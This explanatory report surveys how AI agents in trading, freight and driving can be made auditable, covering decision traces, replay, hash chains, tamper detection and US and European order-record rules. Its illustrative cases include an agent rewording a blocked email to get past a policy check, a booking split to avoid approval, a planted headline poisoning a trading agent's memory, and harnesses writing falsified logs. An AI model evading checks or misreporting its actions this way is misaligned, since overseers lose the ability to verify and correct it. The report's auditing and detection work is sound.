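# Machine-readable records and explanations for AI agents in trading, logistics and self-driving

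## Why systems that act need a record made at the time

An agent is a software system that chooses and carries out actions with effects outside itself. Some agents follow fixed rules, and others run on a trained model. A growing number run on a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text and can also operate other software. Agents buy and sell shares, assign deliveries to couriers, reorder stock and steer cars. When one of them causes a loss or an injury, an auditor has to establish what it did, why, and whether the rules allowed it. An auditor may be a regulator, a crash investigator, a court's expert, the firm's own reviewer, or a program that does some of the work. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to reach a verdict.

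### Predicting and acting

An agent that sends an order to buy a share can change the market, whereas a forecast of the share's price, however wrong, does not change it on its own. The order goes into the exchange's order book, the electronic list of outstanding offers to buy and sell at each price. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the highest bid is $585.33 and 200 shares are for sale at each of $585.94, $585.98 and $586.10. If an agent then orders 400 shares at the best price available, it buys everything on offer at the two lower prices, and the cheapest remaining share costs $586.10. The midpoint between the best bid and the best offer rises by eight cents before any other trader responds.

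The same model can advise or act, depending on whether its output goes to a person or straight to a tool that carries it out. *Auditable LLM Autonomy for Operational Decision-Making* (Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou, 2026) illustrates this with computer operations, where proposing a repair differs from executing it even when the text is identical. A wrong diagnosis may waste some of an engineer's time, but it can do far more damage if it triggers an automatic shutdown.

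### What a later explanation misses

An auditor who waits a month to seek an explanation for a forecast loses little, because the forecast changed nothing and the auditor can still examine the model and its data. Actions are harder to explain later, partly because many cannot be undone. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditable Agents* that LLM agents already delete files, send messages and make payments. A deleted file may have been part of the evidence. Investigators can collect whatever survives, but as Nian and colleagues point out, they cannot recreate evidence that nobody captured.

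An action also changes the situation that prompted it. Once the 400 shares have traded, the order book that the agent responded to no longer exists. If a dispatching system sends the nearest courier across town, a different courier will be nearest when someone reruns the system five minutes later. An auditor who repeats the decision is therefore running the system on different inputs, partly because of the original action.

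Some harm can't be seen in any single step. Nian and colleagues describe an office agent that reads customer records and sends an email. The log shows both actions, and they look ordinary. It doesn't show that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that the agent then reworded the message and got a person's approval. Without the missing steps, nobody can tell whether the agent followed the rule or evaded it. The steps may also be days apart. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of LLM trading agents, gives an invented example involving shares of the chip maker NVIDIA. On Day 1 the agent receives an altered headline about an upgrade and stores a favourable note about the company. Two purchases follow, the first of 2,000 shares on Day 3 and the second of 1,000 on Day 5. A loss on Day 9 prompts a review.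 A reviewer who looks only at Day 5 finds an order consistent with the agent's notes and no trace of the altered headline behind them.

Finally, there is too much for a person to read. The data that Balch and colleagues used for one stock contained 86,615 order events between 9:30 and 10:30 a.m. These came from the whole market rather than one trader, but they give an idea of the scale. At one second per event, a person would need about 24 hours to read them. A program therefore has to check the records first, and it can do so reliably only if they are machine-readable, with fixed and defined fields. Software can quickly compare an order size with a limit, but it has much more difficulty checking a paragraph in which the agent describes its order as prudent.

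### Event log, decision trace and stated reason

People use the word "explanation" for at least three kinds of record, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion. An event log is a time-stamped record of what a system received, did and caused, without its reasons. A decision trace links an action to the inputs, rules, checks, alternatives and approvals behind it. A stated reason is what the agent says or writes about why it acted. The Day 5 order in the invented NVIDIA case shows how they differ.

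| Record | What an auditor can learn from it | For the Day 5 order |
|---|---|---|
| Event log | What happened, and when | An order for 1,000 shares, of which the broker filled 800 |
| Decision trace | What the decision rested on, and who or what allowed it | The headline and its source, the note stored on Day 1, the model and prompt versions, a check against a 3,000-share limit, the desk head's approval |
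| Stated reason | What the agent gave as its reason | "Upgrade signals upside", with 90% confidence |

For older trading software, the event log was largely sufficient. Ren and colleagues observe that the existing rules for such software assume that the logic behind a decision is written down, so anyone who doubts an order can read the code and work out why it was placed. An LLM has no such code, so the order trail still shows what the agent ordered, "but no longer why".

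Stated reasons cannot reliably fill that gap. An LLM will supply one on request, and it usually reads well, but it is sometimes false. The degree to which a stated reason reports what actually produced the action is called its faithfulness. Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou warn against confusing explanation with accountability, because an account can persuade without any support in the data. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes a record with separate searchable fields for intent, observation and inference at every step, which makes thousands of runs comparable. But if the model itself fills in the inference field, the format does little to ensure faithfulness, because the content is still a stated reason.

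Researchers have so far mostly kept the weakest of the three. Ren and colleagues found that the studies in their survey most often recorded reasoning text and time-stamped inputs. Links from an order to the intent behind it and records of human intervention were among the rarest kinds of evidence. No study kept everything a reviewer would need to reconstruct one decision.

### Early proposals

Researchers wanted machines to explain their decisions before LLMs existed. Some early expert systems, which applied hand-written rules to problems such as diagnosis, only replayed their chains of reasoning, and in 1993 William Swartout and Johanna Moore called for better explanations. In 1994 W. Lewis Johnson built agents for simulated air combat that recorded their decisions during a mission and afterwards answered questions about them, including what they would have done in other circumstances. Michael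 van Lent and colleagues did the same for small army units in 2004.

*Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) took up this work and named its goal explainable agency, the general ability of an autonomous agent to explain its decisions and the reasoning that produced them. Its model case is a military robot that carries out a mission alone and is then debriefed. The robot should be able to set out the alternatives it considered, report what it did and explain where events departed from the plan, all in terms people find familiar. So from the start, explainable agency required an agent to record its states, options and choices in memory as it acted.

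Their way of judging success looks weaker today. They wanted to rely mainly on people's ratings of how clear the answers were, how much they trusted the agent, and how well they could predict its behaviour afterwards. The agents they had in mind searched explicitly through possible plans, so a stored list of options and choices was a record of the actual process. An LLM can produce a clear and trusted account without such a list, and it would do well on most of those ratings.

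*The case for an ethical black box* (2017), by the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka, proposes that every robot and autonomous system carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal states. Without such a log, Winfield told the Guardian, an accident investigator will find it "more or less impossible to tell what happened", according to Futurism's *Experts Want Robots to Have an “Ethical Black Box”*. Investigators would use the recorded data to explain what happened, so the robot would not need to be able to explain anything itself.

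In 2021 Falco, Shneiderman and eighteen colleagues, including Winfield and Jirotka, proposed adding independent auditors to the recorder. Under *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, outside auditors would examine highly automated systems much as accountants examine company books. They would check for a risk assessment before deployment, an audit trail during operation, and adherence to local law, using rules with only two outcomes, compliant or non-compliant. The paper also noted that an investigation needs witnesses, physical evidence and people to interpret it all, as well as a recorder. Its point about finance still holds. Trading systems already record each trade for ordinary business purposes, but investigators may need to know more about how the machine's part of the decision came about. In the terms used above, the industry had event logs but lacked decision traces.

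### Could exact replay replace the record?

A software engineer may see no need to store explanations if the inputs and the model are saved, because an auditor can then rerun the decision whenever a question comes up. The auditor also gets a working copy to experiment on, which allows a better test than any written rationale. In the NVIDIA case, a reviewer could rerun Day 5 with and without the headline to see whether the order disappears.

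In principle the engineer is right, even about LLMs. An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next, and a sampler picks one with the help of a pseudo-random number. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy example with four tokens whose probabilities are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. Laid end to end, these fill the interval from 0 to 1. A draw of 0.45 lands in the stretch between 0.30 and 0.60, which belongs to the third token. The same probabilities and the same draw always give the same token. That token joins the text so far, the next step starts from identical text, and so on to the end. In slightly simplified notation, Hydari and Iqbal write the output *Y* as

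*Y* = *D*(*P*(· | *S*), *R*)

where *S* is the agent's state (its goal, conversation, memory, tools and surroundings), *P* the model's probabilities given that state, *R* the state of the random number generator and *D* the sampling procedure. Hold all of these fixed, along with the model's weights and the computer's arithmetic, and the output cannot vary.

A model's arithmetic can vary between identical requests. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is, and batch size affects the order of addition. If two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen. In 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test with 1,000 identical requests for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman. The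 model produced 80 different texts, even though the sampler always took the most probable token and made no random draws. All 1,000 responses agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, the fix raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports results for one class of model layers that match bit for bit across three types of graphics processor.

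A firm that runs the model on its own machines can largely solve the problem of randomness with money and engineering. But many firms rent a model over the internet, and the vendor can update it without notice. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for AI agents, does not guarantee exact replay for such models and treats a rerun next month as "a new experiment".

How much ordinary reruns differ depends on whether one compares decisions or the steps taken to reach them. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, examined 2,957 runs of agents on invented compliance and data-repair cases. Claude Sonnet 4, a hosted model from 2025, reached the same decision in all three attempts on 84% of the data-repair cases, but used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, a trade with a negative price, all three attempts quarantined the record, but only one included a call to escalate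 the matter to a human. An auditor who compared only the final decisions would have missed this difference. These runs used the provider's default settings, so they show what an auditor can expect from an ordinary rerun, but they do not refute exact replay under controlled conditions.

The agent's surroundings are harder to reproduce than its arithmetic. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a saved seed for the random number generator cannot keep a web page or a database row unchanged. The usual remedy is to store the responses the agent received. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) saves every response from the model and from outside tools, files each under a digital fingerprint of the request, and serves the saved copy when the same request recurs during replay. This makes replay exact, but it also undermines most of the engineer's argument, because the replay now depends on a detailed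 record that somebody made at the time. The record also covers only the path the agent took. If the forged headline is removed, the agent may send a query that has no saved response.

The files also need to be organized. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) reports a test in which an LLM audited 44 runs of a system that develops trading strategies. When the files were arranged by stage and linked to one another, the auditor found all the required evidence, and all 44 decisions replayed successfully. With the same files unsorted and the same number of lookups, it found 43.2% of the evidence, and no decision met the test for replay. The successful replays reused the saved output of the model that had judged each strategy rather than running that model again.

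However much data a record holds, it cannot show how other people would have reacted if the agent had acted differently. If an auditor wants to know whether the market would have fallen had the agent not sold, recorded prices cannot settle the question, because the traders behind them were responding to a market in which the agent did sell. Tests of new strategies on old data have the same problem. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023) points out that once an extra order enters a replayed market, the historical orders that follow arrive in an order book their senders never saw, and the replay becomes less realistic the more the agent trades. By the rough figures in *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) for one futures contract, the assumption that nobody reacts is mild when the tested algorithm accounts for 4.5% of trading and strained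 at 6.9%. The problem also affects driving simulations. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built simulated streets from recordings of real drives and found that replaying the recorded traffic inflated the collision rate but under-counted the collisions that the driving system itself caused.

This last obstacle does not affect the narrower question of whether the agent would choose the same action from the same inputs. Replay is the best test of that, and an auditor should want it. But rerunning the model cannot show whether the desk head approved the order or which version of the trading limits applied that afternoon, because those facts were never inside the model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the inputs, the chosen action, any rejected alternatives and the version of the rule or model used to make the choice, so that a reviewer can evaluate the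 decision again without asking the model to invent a rationale. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) calls for an unbroken link from the inputs, through the tools used and the check performed, to the result that the organisation accepted, and does not require identical repetition.

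## What an auditor must be able to establish

How much a record should contain depends on the conclusion an auditor has to draw from it. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues therefore start at the end of an audit. They write out the verdict it should produce and then ask what evidence each part of the verdict needs:

*V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*)

Here *s* is the action under audit, *c* is its context, and *ν* is "comply" or "violate", judged against a stated policy. The symbol *r* stands for the component or chain of components responsible, and *σ* for whatever protects the record from alteration.

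An invented case makes this concrete. A manufacturer uses an agent to rebook delayed freight, under the rule that any booking over 5,000 euros needs prior approval. One Tuesday a shipment of pumps is running late, and the agent moves it to a new carrier for 6,240 euros. The log holds three records:

| Field | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `event` | quote | reply to approval request | booking |
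| `shipment` | P-118 | P-118 | P-118 |
| `time` | 14:03:50 | 14:05:10 | 14:07:30 |
| `amount_eur` | 6,240 | 6,500 | 6,240 |
| `actor` | new carrier | duty manager | rebooking agent |
| `requested_by` | rebooking agent | rebooking agent | delay monitor, for the plant scheduler |
| `approved` | – | yes | – |

The 6,500 euros in Record 2 is the highest price the agent asked the manager to accept. An auditor can read or work out most of the verdict from these fields, but *σ* depends on how the company stores them.

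### The five conditions

For each part of the verdict, Nian and colleagues define a condition that the system must meet and two metrics. These are the conditions with their main metrics:

| Condition | Auditor's question | Main metric |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the record shows |
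| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of policies that the record can settle |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | A level from 0 to 3 |

Record fidelity, the second metric, often reveals gaps that action coverage, the main one, misses. If an agent makes ten bookings and the log includes all ten, its action coverage is 1, even if every price is missing. Record fidelity is the average share of necessary fields preserved for each recorded action. If an auditor needs the shipment, carrier, price and time to reconstruct a booking, a log that lacks only the prices has a fidelity of 0.75, but it is missing the field needed to check the 5,000-euro rule.

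Lifecycle coverage is the share of phases, such as retries, approvals and handoffs between agents, that a log shows. The office agent's reworded email looked ordinary because the log lacked this coverage. Phases differ in length, so a log that shows 90% of them may lack one step or a thousand. A companion metric therefore adds up the missing steps or time. Neither metric can distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase, but they regard the problem as open.

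Attribution means tracing an action from the component that took it back to whoever started the process. For the pumps, the chain runs from the rebooking agent through the delay monitor to the plant scheduler. Only complete chains count, so a log that names just the rebooking agent scores zero for this booking. Aegis, the same group's tool, checks an agent's actions before they run and adds about 8 milliseconds to each. Even Aegis records the immediate actor more reliably than the chain behind it.

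A run counts as auditable if its metrics reach thresholds that the deploying organisation sets. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on setting them, so two companies could disagree about whether the same run is auditable. A more basic difficulty is that the share of actions recorded can't be calculated from the log alone, because the log doesn't show how many actions took place. A researcher who staged the run knows the total, but an investigator has to get it from another source.

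### Checking the 5,000-euro rule

A program can check the booking in three steps. First, it reads the price in Record 3, which is 6,240. This is more than 5,000, so the booking needed approval. Next, it looks for a reply about the same shipment in which `approved` is "yes", and finds Record 2. Finally, it compares the times. The reply came at 14:05:10, before the booking at 14:07:30, so the verdict is "comply". If the manager had answered "no", or had answered "yes" at 14:09, the verdict would have been "violate".

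Without the `approved` field, the log would still show that the duty manager replied, when, and about what price. But the reply may have been a refusal, so the program cannot return either verdict. Nian and colleagues add a third result for such cases, "undecidable", written ⊥. The result would still be ⊥ if the company also logged the truck's position every second.

Their Proposition 1 states this generally. Let *F*(π) be the fields that a policy π needs, *S*(π) the steps whose records could help to decide it, and *R*(*s*) the fields about step *s* that an auditor can recover from the log *L*. In this slightly simplified notation:

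If some *f* in *F*(π) is absent from *R*(*s*) for every *s* in *S*(π), then π(*L*) = ⊥.

The proof takes two lines. To decide the policy, an auditor needs the relevant steps to supply, between them, every field in *F*(π). If none of those steps supplies *f*, their combined fields lack it too, and the policy stays undecided. Nian and colleagues concede that this is not a deep result, and it depends mostly on what "needs" means. It is useful in design because omitting one field can make a whole class of rules uncheckable, so a company should list its rules before it chooses its fields.

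Read literally, though, the proposition is too strong for rules with conditions. If the new carrier had charged 4,200 euros, the price alone would have shown compliance, even without an approval field. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) had already presented a method for such cases. It treats each elementary statement as true, false or unknown, settles as much of the policy as the log allows, and returns the rest. The freight rule becomes "the price is at most 5,000 euros, or somebody approved the booking beforehand". At 4,200 euros the first half is true, so the booking complies. At 6,240 euros without the `approved` field, the first half is false and the second unknown, so the method returns "somebody approved the booking beforehand". This is more useful than "undecidable" because it shows the auditor what to look for.

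Garg and colleagues examined the 84 clauses on sending health information in HIPAA, the US health privacy law. They estimated that software could settle every elementary statement in 17 clauses and at least 80% of them in another 24. Some of the others depend on things like whether a hospital believed that a death was suspicious, which a record field can't settle without a person's judgement. Nian and colleagues likewise limit their framework to structural policies, meaning rules a machine can check.

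An undecidable result is also different from a violation. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping group, illustrates the difference with an invented case in which emails need a permit from a server. For one email, the server's log is complete for the period and contains no permit, so the email broke the rule. For another, a storage migration destroyed an hour of the log. A permit may have existed, so reporting a violation would be wrong, although losing the log is itself a failing. In the freight case, a missing approval counts against the agent only if the auditor knows that the approval system kept all its records.

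### Hash chains and signatures

A program that checks the rule will accept a forged approval as if it were real. Nian and colleagues define four levels of protection against forgery. At level 0, someone can alter an entry without detection. At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but the entries are not cryptographically linked. Level 2 links them with a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures.

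A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. In a hash chain, each record's fingerprint depends on its own contents and on the fingerprint before it. A toy version for the three freight records takes the previous fingerprint, multiplies it by 7, adds the amount in euros and keeps the last four digits:

| Record | Amount | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,240 | 0 × 7 + 6,240 = 6,240 | 6240 |
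| 2 | 6,500 | 6,240 × 7 + 6,500 = 50,180 | 0180 |
| 3 | 6,240 | 180 × 7 + 6,240 = 7,500 | 7500 |

Suppose someone later raises the approved maximum in Record 2 to 9,500 euros. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 3180 instead of 0180. If the forger also corrects that fingerprint, Record 3's fingerprint no longer matches, because it should now be 8500. This toy method is easy to cheat, since adding exactly 10,000 euros to an amount doesn't change the fingerprint. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, each row's hash covers the previous hash, a sequence number and the row's main fields, so a checker can also tell a missing row from an altered one.

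A forger with access to the whole table can still recompute everything from Record 2 on, and the new chain will be consistent. Dropping the last record also leaves a valid, shorter chain. A digital signature makes this harder. The signer computes it from the data with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the approval system signs the final fingerprint, 7500, a forger without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for 8500.

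A company that holds the signing key can rewrite its own log and sign it again undetected, unless someone outside has kept an earlier hash. For this reason, *aiAuthZ* lets operators deposit the latest hash in external storage that accepts only additions. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) had already described a log for cases where the keeper is not trusted. The keeper must prove to auditors that individual events are still present and that the current log is consistent with what they saw before. As Nian and colleagues note, a signature added in June also cannot show whether someone changed the log in May.

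### Intact records with something missing

All of this protects a record after someone has written it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the writer falsifies the record. The writer in their study is the harness, the software that runs an agent, calls tools for it and keeps its log. They gave one harness a hash chain and made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never wrote. The chain verified all 28 times because the falsehoods were already in the records when they were hashed.

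Gaps also arise without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, the records of 19 of its 28 runs with one model lacked calls the model had made. Careful reading did not reliably reveal altered records. When Dai and colleagues made a single change to a record, one LLM examiner detected 49% of the changes and wrongly flagged 5% of clean records. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of clean records.

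Zhao gives a short proof that no amount of protection can close this gap. The proof compares two possible versions of the same day. In one, the freight agent makes two bookings, both approved. In the other, it also makes a third booking without approval and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, so no reliable method that reads only the log can conclude that every booking was approved. Signatures don't help, because the signed logs are identical too. Proving a violation is much easier, since it takes only one authentic booking and a complete approval log that contains no approval for it.

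The remedy is a second record that the agent and its harness do not write. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger of everything that passed between harness and model, the processes started and the files changed, and compared it with the harness's log in both directions. On runs with a model they had not used before, under rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It matters where the second record is collected. When the researchers made a harness report to the model that a failed test had passed, the false result also entered the log of model traffic, but the separate log of processes exposed it in all 11 runs where it occurred.

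These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not carry over to freight or trading. The principle should carry over more easily, because agents in those fields usually deal with other parties who keep their own records. An auditor can, for example, compare the agent's log with the new carrier's list of accepted bookings. But none of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

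### When the logs are gone

Sometimes the auditor has no log. For example, several LLM agents may have written a report together, and someone has pasted the text into an email without noting which agent wrote what. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text itself can carry that information, using a method they call implicit execution tracing.

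Each agent has its own secret key. As the agent writes, its key slightly shifts the token probabilities, which leaves a statistical pattern that a reader would not notice. The auditor holds a list of all the keys. A program moves a window of 64 tokens along the finished text, scores how well each key fits, and marks a boundary where the pattern changes. It then assigns each stretch of text to the agent whose key fits best.

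The tests covered groups of four, five and six agents arranged in a chain, a star or a tree, with 484 samples for each combination. The method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of the tokens to the right agent. Two LLMs that tried to sort the text by reading it scored below 33%. Two existing watermarking schemes, adapted to give each agent its own key, reached 74.4% to 84.2%, so most of the success comes from watermarking in general rather than from this particular scheme.

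A second experiment, on a different set of transcripts, tested whether an LLM judge could identify which agent had caused a failure. Given marked transcripts with the agents' names in place, the judge picked the right agent in 33% to 54% of cases, depending on the procedure. When the researchers removed every identifier, accuracy on ordinary transcripts was between 0% and 4.2%. With names recovered from the hidden patterns, it was 21.5% to 24.5%, still below the result with the original names. The figures above 0.8 are for identifying who wrote each token, not who caused a failure. The judge found the step where the error occurred in only 4% to 15% of cases, little better than without the method.

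Results like these can give an investigator leads but cannot support a verdict. The method also depends on preparation, because it works only if the agents carried their keys from the start. Replacing a tenth of the text segments with unmarked text lowered token accuracy by 5.6 points, and the researchers did not test deliberate forgery. In the freight case, an investigator could use the pattern to identify the agent that wrote a message to the carrier, but not to establish whether the duty manager had approved the price.

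### Complete traces and justified decisions

The freight log could be complete, signed and confirmed by the carrier even if the agent had no good reason to rebook. Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou call a trace complete if it contains the linked material needed to reconstruct the decision: the evidence consulted, the checks performed, the tools called, the constraints in force and the final action. They call it sufficient if this material shows that the decision was supportable on the evidence available at the time.

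Suppose the agent relied on a position report from 8:00, although a newer one from 13:30 showed the original truck back on schedule. If the log identifies both reports, the trace is complete and shows a poor decision, even though the booking complied with the 5,000-euro rule. If instead the truck made up the lost time after 14:07:30, this does not count against the agent, because nobody could have known it when the agent made the booking.

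The auditor needs to see the evidence itself to judge whether it was sufficient. A note such as "shipment delayed" contains only the agent's summary and omits the age of the report. Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou recommend fixed references to the material as it stood at retrieval, or queries that an auditor can rerun against versioned data. They advise against logging everything because extensive capture slows systems, fills storage and accumulates sensitive data. The amount of detail should depend on the risk of the decision.

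### Are five conditions enough?

The verdict of Nian and colleagues does not cover this kind of judgement. A company could partly fix this by adding a rule, for example that no agent may rebook based on a position report more than an hour old. Such a rule can deal with the age of evidence, but a rule for weighing two conflicting reports is much harder to write.

Nian and colleagues argue that five conditions suffice because each part of the verdict needs exactly one. This shows that the conditions fit this verdict, but the verdict may still leave out something an auditor needs. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof of completeness.

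The most important omission is the reason for an action. Suppose the agent splits the pumps into two bookings of 3,120 euros, five minutes apart. Each booking complies because it is below the limit, but an auditor would also want to know whether the agent split the load to avoid asking for approval. The company could add up all bookings for a shipment, but only if it had anticipated this trick. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a wider standard for auditability, under which developers also log how an agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. A rejected plan for a single booking at 6,240 euros would be strong evidence that the agent was avoiding approval. If the model itself writes these entries, they are still stated reasons, and the same doubts about faithfulness apply.

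Nian and colleagues consider three candidates for a sixth condition and reject them all. They place interpretability largely under record fidelity. But fidelity measures how many fields survive, and a field that reads `reason_code: 47` survives even if nobody remembers what 47 means. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) treat interpretability separately from auditability and ask for explanations that give testable evidence about why an agent acted. Their list describes trustworthiness as a whole, so it does not refute Nian and colleagues' five conditions, but treating interpretability separately seems right.

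The framework defines timeliness as the delay between a violation and the point at which the record allows an auditor to establish it, but its definition of an auditable run doesn't include that delay. An agent could meet every threshold even if its violations came to light only a year later, by which time it may have repeated the same mistake thousands of times. Nian and colleagues say that agents with physical effects or real-time safety constraints may require further conditions.

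They class privacy as a constraint on how a company designs its records. This is reasonable, since erasing a customer's name doesn't make a verdict more reliable. But meeting that constraint can remove evidence needed for a verdict. *aiAuthZ* erases old encrypted contents but keeps the hashes and the outcome of each decision, so the chain can still be verified. If the price of the pumps was in the erased part, an auditor could confirm that the booking had passed its check but could no longer repeat the check.

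## Stock-market order records in the United States and Europe

Stock markets had machine-readable records long before AI agents became a concern. For decades, US regulators investigating a trade sent the broker a questionnaire printed on blue paper. By the late 1980s there was too much trading for paper, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the exchanges replaced the form with an electronic one in a standard format. These "electronic blue sheets" are still in use. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) recounts this history and notes the sheets' main weakness, which is that they cover only completed trades. An order that a program places and then cancels never appears in them.

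### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices were already down by more than 4% when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Some individual shares lost 15% during the fall. These figures come from the official report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the report's summary.

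The staffs traced the fall to a trader who used a simple program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 9,000 in the next. Heavier trading therefore made it sell faster, even when the extra volume came from other programs passing the same contracts back and forth.

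The program's rule fits in one sentence, so nobody had to guess why it traded as it did. It was harder to work out what everyone else had done. According to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), the SEC analysed data for the preliminary report on more than 19 billion traded shares, along with the best quotes for over 7,800 securities on each exchange in each millisecond of the day. The CFTC's page *STAFF REPORT ON MAY 6, 2010 MARKET EVENTS* dates that report to 18 May and the final one to 30 September, 147 days after the crash.

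Some of the delay was unavoidable because the staffs also had to interview traders, but having the data split across systems made it worse. One system held orders for Nasdaq-listed shares, another held options orders, and some exchanges had their own audit trails. To follow an order from one system to another, an investigator had to convert the formats and then find a field that both systems shared, and sometimes there wasn't one. Even the final report, published in 2010, was incomplete. It did not identify Navinder Sarao, whom US prosecutors charged in 2015 with manipulation that included large E-mini orders on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. People still dispute how much his orders contributed to the crash.

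The SEC proposed a remedy on 26 May 2010, twenty days after the crash. Its Rule 613, adopted in 2012, required the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a single database of orders across all US share and options markets. The SEC approved the detailed plan in 2016, and the exchanges reported in July 2024 that the system was fully in place. The CAT does not cover futures, so if the same E-mini program ran today, the database would show the turmoil it caused in shares but not the program's own orders.

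### One order in the US record

Suppose a pension fund asks its broker to buy 1,000 shares, and the broker's program sends the order to an exchange. The exchange finds sellers for 600 shares, and the broker cancels the rest. With simplified identifiers and some duplicate reports left out, the CAT receives this:

| Event | Reporting firm | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Broker receives the order for 1,000 shares | Broker | B-17 |
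| Broker routes it to the exchange | Broker | B-17, R-5 |
| Exchange receives it | Exchange | R-5, X-902 |
| Exchange executes 600 shares | Exchange | X-902 |
| Exchange cancels 400 shares | Exchange | X-902 |

No identifier appears in all five rows. B-17 connects the broker's two reports, R-5 connects the broker to the exchange, and X-902 connects the events at the exchange. Software at the central database follows these connections from row to row, a method the plan calls a "daisy chain", and gives all five events a common CAT-Order-ID. An investigator can then retrieve the order's full history with one search.

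If the broker types R-6 instead of R-5, the two firms' records no longer link, and the exchange appears to have executed an order that nobody sent. The error is visible because the broker and the exchange each report the handover, which gives an independent second record, like the carrier's list of bookings in the freight case. Some trading firms want to end this double reporting for orders sent to exchanges because it costs money. That would remove the cross-check, and the SEC has asked whether reports from only one side would be less accurate.

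Firms must report by 8 a.m. Eastern Time on the day after the trade, and the database's operator tells them about errors by noon. Regulators can see the raw data by 8 a.m. on the second day. Firms have until 8 a.m. on the third day to send corrections, and regulators get the corrected and linked version by the sixth day. On that timetable, investigators in 2010 would have had linked share and options orders in little more than a week. The data would still arrive far too late to help regulators stop a trading program while it was disrupting the market.

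Regulators use a code called the CCID to follow one customer across several brokers. The broker converts the customer's social security or tax number into an interim value, and a separate part of the database converts that value into the final code, so the CAT never holds the social security or tax number. The method works less well for foreign customers. Someone who shows a passport to one broker and an identity card to another may get two codes, and an investigator who searches for one will miss the trades recorded under the other.

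The CAT accepts reports in a range of formats, which its operator then has to convert. SEC staff say this makes the data harder to process and interpret. The SEC has asked whether every firm should instead report in FIX, a message format that the industry already uses for electronic orders.

### The European codes for algorithms

The US record lists the terms of an order, such as its price, size and type, but these terms do not include the program that decided to place it. European records do include it. They rest on MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, and on a set of detailed regulatory technical standards (RTS) that have applied since January 2018. RTS 24 lists the fields that an exchange or other trading venue must keep for every order. For an invented order that a trading firm places with its own money, some of them would look like this:

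| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Firm that submitted the order | The firm's legal entity identifier |
| Investment decision within firm | Algorithm 2207 |
| Execution within firm | Algorithm 0031 |
| Event | New order |
| Date and time | 10:00:00.000250 |
| Sequence number | 81440 |

Algorithm 2207 decided to buy the shares, and algorithm 0031 decided where and when to send the order. If a person had made either decision, the field would contain that person's code instead. A related standard, RTS 22, requires each algorithm's code to be unique to a set of program code or a trading strategy. The firm must use it consistently and never give it to another algorithm.

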